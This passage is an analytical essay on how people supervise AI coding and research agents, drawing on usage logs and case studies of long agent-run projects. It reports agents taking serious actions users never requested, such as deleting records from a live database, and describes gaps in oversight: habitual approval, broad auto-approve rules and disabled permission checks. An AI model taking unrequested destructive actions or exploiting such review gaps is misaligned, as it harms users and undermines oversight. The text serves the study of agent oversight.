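Corrections appear only in the largest category of interruptions, which also includes missing context. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of how many errors people caught. The agent's questions don't reveal the mistakes it makes confidently, and Anthropic warns that the agent may also stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

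Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person had some involvement in 87% of the simplest actions but 67% of the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so complex projects may get the least step-by-step review even when they have the most steps where something could go wrong.

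Results can improve even as people intervene less. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models could explain both changes, so these figures don't show that intervening less caused the improvement.

### Who plans and who executes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labelled each one as made by the person or the agent. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and what code to write.

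On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This is close to what practitioners wanted in the 2020 survey, in which every role preferred people to set the requirements. But some important choices may look like details of execution. For example, a manager may ask for a model that predicts cancellations and the agent may then choose which columns to load. The manager could control the plan without ever seeing that the choice of columns ruined the model.

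The study also rated how well each person seemed to understand the task, using signs such as how precise their instructions were and what they asked the agent to check. This was separate from programming skill. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if they could specify the rules for reconciling accounts and notice a case the program mishandled.

In expert sessions, the agent took about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five in novice sessions. Novice sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it in 19% of cases and everyone else in 5% to 7%. Most of the benefit came from moving beyond novice level, so a company may not need its leading specialist to supervise every agent.

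A person's profession mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Verified success is too generous a measure to reveal silent faults, so this small gap does not necessarily contradict the experiment in which Python skill helped people fix them. To count as a verified success, a session must be judged favourably by a model that reads the transcript, and it must show at least one firm sign of success, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit approval. A cancellation model that relied on Churn Reason could easily meet this standard, because the code would run and a manager would be pleased with the score.

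The link between expertise and success may also be partly circular, since Anthropic's models inferred both from the same transcript. When an agent misunderstands a request, the exchange that follows could make a competent person look confused. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and broad occupation, which reduced other differences but didn't remove the circularity.

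### Rejected plans and approved commands

Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic suggests this is because people examine plans more closely and often approve single actions out of habit. Testers in its experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which supports the explanation about habit.

A rejection rate doesn't show whether people rejected the right plans. Suppose 30 out of 100 plans are flawed and two reviewers each reject 39.

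| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans rejected | 30 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Sound plans rejected | 9 of 70 | 27 of 70 |
| Overall rejection rate | 39% | 39% |

Reviewer A catches every flaw, while Reviewer B rejects flawed and sound plans at almost the same rate, so B's reviews do little except cause delay. The 3% rejection rate for single actions is just as ambiguous. If 1% of the requests are dangerous, someone who rejects 3% might be catching all of the dangerous ones or none. People may also reject a good plan because reading it gave them a better idea.

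The two rates also cover different amounts of work, because one plan can include many actions. Suppose a task involves 16 requests and a person has an independent 3% chance of rejecting each one. The chance of at least one rejection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, the same as the rate for plans. People may therefore object to a similar share of tasks either way, but reviewing the plan takes one decision instead of 16.

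Many users had also stopped the agent from asking about some actions, so the 3% does not cover everything it did. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. In 43% of cases, the rule was broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Logs are more informative when they record both the type of review and what happened afterwards. Anthropic linked the two for sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. A model searched these sessions for actions that the user had not explicitly requested and that were as serious as deleting records from a live database. It found them in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in which an automated check reviewed each action. Users chose the type of review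 themselves and may have done riskier work with one than the other. The percentages also don't apply to sessions that weren't flagged.

All these logs come from one company's products, and the Claude Code logs consist mostly of software work. None of the nine categories in the study of 400,000 sessions specifically covers building machine learning models. Programmers can often test an agent's work by running it, but a model with data leakage may still run without errors. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer-running agents, so similar figures from other companies would be useful.

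### Interventions in long research projects

Reports on several long projects describe the interventions in more detail. Li and colleagues describe their work on search ranking at Meta. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes ten weeks in which an agent designed image-recognition models. In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues had an agent improve a program that predicts another model's decisions, partly from measurements of that model's internal workings.

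Two other projects used agents for scientific computing. In *MatHarness*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the surfaces of copper-zinc alloys, and in *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) produced a paper on reconstructing maps of sea temperature. Li and colleagues give examples of interventions but no total, while the other four teams give a count.

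| Project | Interventions | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Safdar and Saadeldin | 9 in ten weeks | 1 initial brief, 2 repairs to the agent's routine, 1 expansion of its tools, 2 changes of scale or dataset, 2 changes of direction, 1 decision to stop |
| Zhong and colleagues | 22 in 25.5 hours | 15 for setup and process, 3 suggestions about direction, 3 involving code, 1 clarification of the rules |
| Fei and colleagues | 16 in about two weeks | 1 initial specification, 4 corrections or limits on method, 2 changes of goal, 9 approvals or escalations |
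| Chen and colleagues | 4 in about 14 hours | 1 initial brief, 1 change of direction, 1 clarification, 1 round of comments on a draft |

The totals depend on what each team counted. Chen and colleagues counted four interventions, but did not include a check of the paper's claims, which a person requested after the agents had written the paper. Fei and colleagues' count is probably the most complete, because people could intervene only through messages and decisions that the software recorded.

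The labels can also make an intervention look less important than it was. Zhong and colleagues classify permission to edit some shared program files as process management. Yet that permission enabled at least two of the nine advances they list, including a better way to measure which inputs affected the model's decisions. Safdar and Saadeldin describe all their interventions as strategic and say that the agent chose every experiment. But in one intervention they gave the agent five example directions, and it later tried adaptations of all five. They acknowledge that the examples influenced its choices.

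### What followed each intervention

| Type | What people did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the goal | Li and colleagues gave most of the weight to predicting what users did after a click | The final model raised search volume by 0.23% in a live test |
| Changing direction | Zhong and colleagues told a stalled agent to "try more radical approaches" | It devised the first version to beat the strongest existing method in its tests |
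| Changing direction | Zhong and colleagues later asked for "ground-breaking ideas" | It spent 4.5 hours on ideas that all made the results worse |
| Giving the agent more freedom | Safdar and Saadeldin allowed changes to the code and gave access to research papers | The share of experiments that changed the code rose from 5% to 76% |
| Setting a limit | Zhong and colleagues ruled out altering the test inputs | The agent had to find a method that followed the rules |
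| Repairing the system | Zhong and colleagues rewrote the evaluation software | Evaluations ran five times faster |
| Making a correction permanent | Fei and colleagues turned technical fixes into reusable instructions | The same problems did not recur |
| Stopping | Safdar and Saadeldin ended a phase in which only two of 18 ideas had worked | The team avoided spending more computing time on small variations |

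Much of the human work was maintenance. In Zhong and colleagues' project, 15 of the 22 inputs dealt with tasks such as logging in, restarting the agent and making it keep records. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study of software that finds relevant telephone-company support tickets, also found that the agents often needed people to resolve operational problems. This work is needed to keep the agents running, but it requires little judgement about the research. Turning each fix into an instruction, as Fei and colleagues did, should reduce this work and follows Herrmann's advice to redesign a system that repeatedly needs the same intervention.

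Changing the objective at Meta required knowledge that the agents lacked. Li and colleagues had compared earlier gains in testing with results from real users of the search engine, and found that predicting later activity was a better guide to those results than predicting clicks. They gave later activity 70% of the weight in the new objective and clicks 30%. Like the engineers' other changes, this took effect at the next iteration.

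The final decision to launch the model also involved a tradeoff outside the agents' objective, which measured only prediction quality. The new model increased searches but made suggestions slower to appear, and the team accepted the delay. Optimizing the objective did not require the agents to report this tradeoff. Even when a metric is well chosen, a person may still have to make a decision at the end.

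Evidence for changing an agent's direction is less consistent. In the earlier version of Meta's system, the agent tried eight changes to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, and all eight failed. Engineers then told it to work on the model's architecture instead. The agent's success rate on that version's main task was 15.6%. If changes to the optimiser were as likely to succeed as its other ideas, eight failures in a row would still happen about a quarter of the time. The failures alone were therefore weak evidence for abandoning the optimiser, though the engineers may have had other reasons.

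Zhong and colleagues gave the agent three suggestions about direction, and one led to a clear improvement. After 21 experiments with small changes, they asked for something more radical, and the agent devised the successful solution itself. Their request for ground-breaking ideas led to a long detour. They also suggested a specific technique, and testing it confirmed the agent's earlier judgement that it was not worth pursuing.

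*Agora* (2026) describes a similar intervention among many agents that shared results through a common code repository. When progress stalled, one cluster of similar ideas accounted for more than a third of all activity. The researchers changed the software to show these clusters and favour variety. An agent that cited the new summary then reported the first success with a different type of component. Its score of 1.9297 was worse than the 1.9158 the project had already reached (lower is better), so greater variety did not immediately produce a better model.

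### A stalled search for better architectures

Safdar and Saadeldin's project shows how hard it is to work out what an intervention achieved. The agent began with a model that classified 69.7% of a set of small photographs correctly. The first idea it kept raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, about four-fifths of its eventual improvement on that dataset. People had not yet changed the agent's direction or tools, so their later interventions can explain only part of the remaining fifth.

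The agent's progress then slowed. Only six of the last 29 experiments in the first phase succeeded, with an average gain of 0.17 points. In response, people gave the agent access to research papers, required it to use them to justify each idea, and allowed it to change the code. In the next phase, 38% of experiments succeeded and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%.

Safdar and Saadeldin think an agent's productivity in long projects depends most on the tools and actions available to it. Their evidence fits that view but can't separate the effects of the papers and the new permission. An agent will change code more often once people allow it to. The average successful experiment also brought a slightly smaller gain than in the first phase, even without counting the exceptional first idea.

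People also had to tell the agent to reconsider old choices when conditions changed. Two training techniques that had reduced accuracy on the first dataset improved it on a harder one, but the agent initially kept the old settings. As with the competitor's arrival in San Diego, the earlier decisions had been reasonable and became wrong only when the task changed. A company could trigger this review automatically whenever a pipeline receives a new dataset.

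In the last phase, the agent repeatedly wrote that it should try a fundamentally different approach, then proposed another small variation. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of this to the rule for accepting changes, which kept an experiment only if it immediately improved the best score. A radical idea that needed several steps to improve the score would be rejected at the first step. If they are right, changing the rule once would work better than repeatedly telling the agent to be bold.

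Software caught some of the technical errors in these projects. Fei and colleagues' AI auditor found that the draft's main claim compared two metal surfaces with different amounts of a chemical on them, and further calculations overturned the claim. In the sea-temperature project, AI reviewers found a dating error that made some of the statistical uncertainty ranges meaningless. But a person made the agents switch from synthetic data to real measurements after they had completed one round of research. The synthetic study could have had no coding errors and still been of little interest.

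### Success by type of research task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without such help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

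Researchers therefore have more reason to check inference code than an agent's report on a training run, if mistakes in each do similar harm. But the harm may differ, and a 21% failure rate would be too high if a missed problem could waste weeks of training. The figures also cover only the tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to give to agents, and agents might do worse on the rest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that agents need substantial steering to succeed at complex work. That is plausible, but the figure doesn't show that steering caused the success, because people may have intervened just as often in the tasks that failed. The analysis also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, and an AI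 classifier could have counted some silent errors as successes.

At OpenAI, people still mostly chose what to study, and high-level planning made up a very small part of the agents' output. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) tested letting agents make that choice. Its agents completed five papers without research input from people, but AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality. In development runs, changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the agents did. A brief intervention at the start can therefore have a large effect, although these results don't show whether a person would have chosen a better question.

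Agents also make different choices from people after receiving a project's context. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), agents made 456 attempts to reconstruct decisions from 152 papers that a leading conference had selected for talks, and they frequently missed important decisions. This measures similarity to human researchers more than quality, because a different decision isn't necessarily worse.

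In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished conference submissions, so the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the submissions reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. These reviewers knew the subjects unusually well, though they may have preferred their own approaches. Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result shows that an agent can do all the technical work on a project and still produce research that an expert would reject.

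### Missing comparisons

Case reports probably make both agents and interventions look more successful than they are. Teams are more likely to describe a project if it produced a better model than if engineers redirected an agent several times and then gave up. Chen and colleagues argue that page limits add to this problem by encouraging researchers to tell a tidy story and leave out negative results. The published reports do include failures, such as the 4.5-hour detour in Zhong and colleagues' project, but mostly in projects that achieved something.

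No report shows what would have happened without the intervention, which makes success after a stall especially hard to interpret. People tend to step in when progress has stopped, as the supervisors of the robot arm did, and progress often resumes without help. In the slow period of Safdar and Saadeldin's project, 21% of experiments still succeeded. At that rate, an agent would have a 91% chance of at least one success in its next ten experiments, so a useless suggestion made just before them would probably have seemed to work.

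Comparing an agent's project with a person's doesn't solve this either, because work on one may draw on the other. The study of telephone-company tickets found that agents greatly reduced development time, but its researchers warn that the human and agent efforts were not independent. The experiment with seven schedules of expert input avoided this by running the same topics with and without help, but its expert was scripted.

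A team with a working pipeline could make a similar comparison when someone decides to intervene, by saving the state of the project, giving the new instruction to one copy of the agent, and letting another continue without it. At Meta, continuing without an instruction for ten extra iterations would have added about 8% to a 131-iteration campaign. One pair of runs could differ by luck, so the team would need to repeat the comparison for many interventions. It would also have to include interventions that engineers expected to fail, or the results would have the same bias as the case reports.
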